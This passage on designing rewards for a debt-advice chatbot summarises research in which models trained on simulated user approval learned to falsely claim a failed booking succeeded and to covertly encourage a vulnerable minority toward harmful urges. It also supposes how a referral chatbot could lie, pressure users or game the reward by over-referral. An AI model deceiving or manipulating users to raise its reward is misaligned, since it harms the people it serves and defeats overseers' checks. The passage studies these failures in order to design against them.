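SAHELI selected the people to call, and health workers spoke with them. A chatbot that writes its own messages has more ways to raise its score, including some that are bad for the user.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. In one task, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket. The user could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip.

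In another task, simulated users described urges such as taking drugs, and only 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging them to act on those urges. The model learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the study shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often training with real people would produce it.

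A chatbot that is rewarded when the tenant says he has had help could similarly tell him that it sent his form even though the transfer failed. If the reward were based on the debt line's records instead, the chatbot would gain nothing from that lie, but it could still gain from pressuring him. It could keep raising the subject until he gave in, refuse to help with his letter until he had called, or tell him he might be evicted next week. A rater who does not know housing law may think an exaggerated warning is responsible, so the developer would have to check warnings against official guidance.

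Random checks could miss this pressure if the chatbot applied it to only a few people. If it pressured 2% of users, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of finding no examples. Reviewers should also read extra conversations with users who seem frightened or unusually dependent on the chatbot.

A model can also easily raise its score by referring people who don't need an adviser. Suppose Policy B also refers 100 people who only have a question about a bill, and 30 of them contact the debt line. Its total rises from 18 arrivals to 48. If the line can take only 20 people and does not know who needs help most, it will serve seven or eight of the 18 who needed an adviser.

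A model could also learn to favour services that answer quickly. If a crisis text line replies in two minutes and a debt adviser in two days, both count as first contact within a week, but a referral to the text line is more likely to be rewarded. The model might therefore send a tenant who owes two months' rent to a crisis counsellor, who could offer sympathy but wouldn't resolve the debt.

### A reward with limits

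A better reward would be based on whether the person was better off. Two weeks after the chat, the developer could ask the tenant how much closer he was to solving his problem and turn the answer into a score from 0 to 1. The developer should ask the same question of everyone who needed help and agreed to follow-up, including people the chatbot did not refer. A tenant who wrote to his landlord and agreed a repayment plan would then count as a success, and the 40 people whom Policy B left out would affect its score. Confirmed arrivals would still help check what people reported.

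The chatbot's score should then include a penalty for using an adviser's time, which rises as the queue grows. Suppose the score for a tenant with a court date would be 0.8 with an adviser and 0.2 without one, while the score for someone with a question about a bill would be 0.9 with an adviser and 0.8 without. The adviser adds 0.6 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so if the penalty is 0.3 on a busy day, only the tenant's referral is worthwhile. On a quiet day the penalty might be 0.05, which would make both referrals worthwhile.

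A conversation should get the lowest score if it contains a false claim about danger, eligibility or what the chatbot has done, whatever happens afterwards. If honesty were just one more item in this sum, a large enough benefit could make up for a lie. The lowest score should also apply when a chatbot withholds other help to make someone call, or keeps pressing after a clear refusal. The chatbot could still ask once why the person refused, and return to the subject if the situation changed. A rule against ever mentioning the referral again would be too strict, especially since newer chatbots already give up sooner than older ones.

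Emergencies need a fixed minimum standard. If someone may be in immediate danger, the chatbot should ask about their safety and offer a suitable emergency contact, even if it predicts they will not use it. A developer should not let a model learn how to handle emergencies by trial and error, because each error could be fatal. Clinicians can test the replies before release, and their tests should include therapy exercises and fiction, where offering a crisis line may be inappropriate.

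| Part of the reward | How to score it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit the person reports | A follow-up question, with arrivals as a check | Hindsight ratings worked in simulated shopping; nobody appears to have tried them for referrals |
| Honesty | Compare claims with system records and official guidance | Filtering the training data stopped some lies but led to subtler steering |
| Respect for refusal | Reviewers read conversations after a refusal | Untested as a limit in training |
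| Service capacity | A price that rises with the queue | A fixed limit on calls worked in SAHELI; a price on chatbot referrals is untested |
| Emergency standard | Clinicians test replies before release | Such tests exist, but their effect on whether people get help is unknown |

Nobody has tested the whole combination, and the weights and penalties in the reward are matters of judgement that debt advisers and people who have used debt advice should help settle. A developer could first use the reward to choose between two chatbots with human-written instructions, in a randomised trial run with the debt line's agreement. If the higher-scoring chatbot did not leave more people better off, the score would be flawed, and training a model on it would only make the flaw harder to find.
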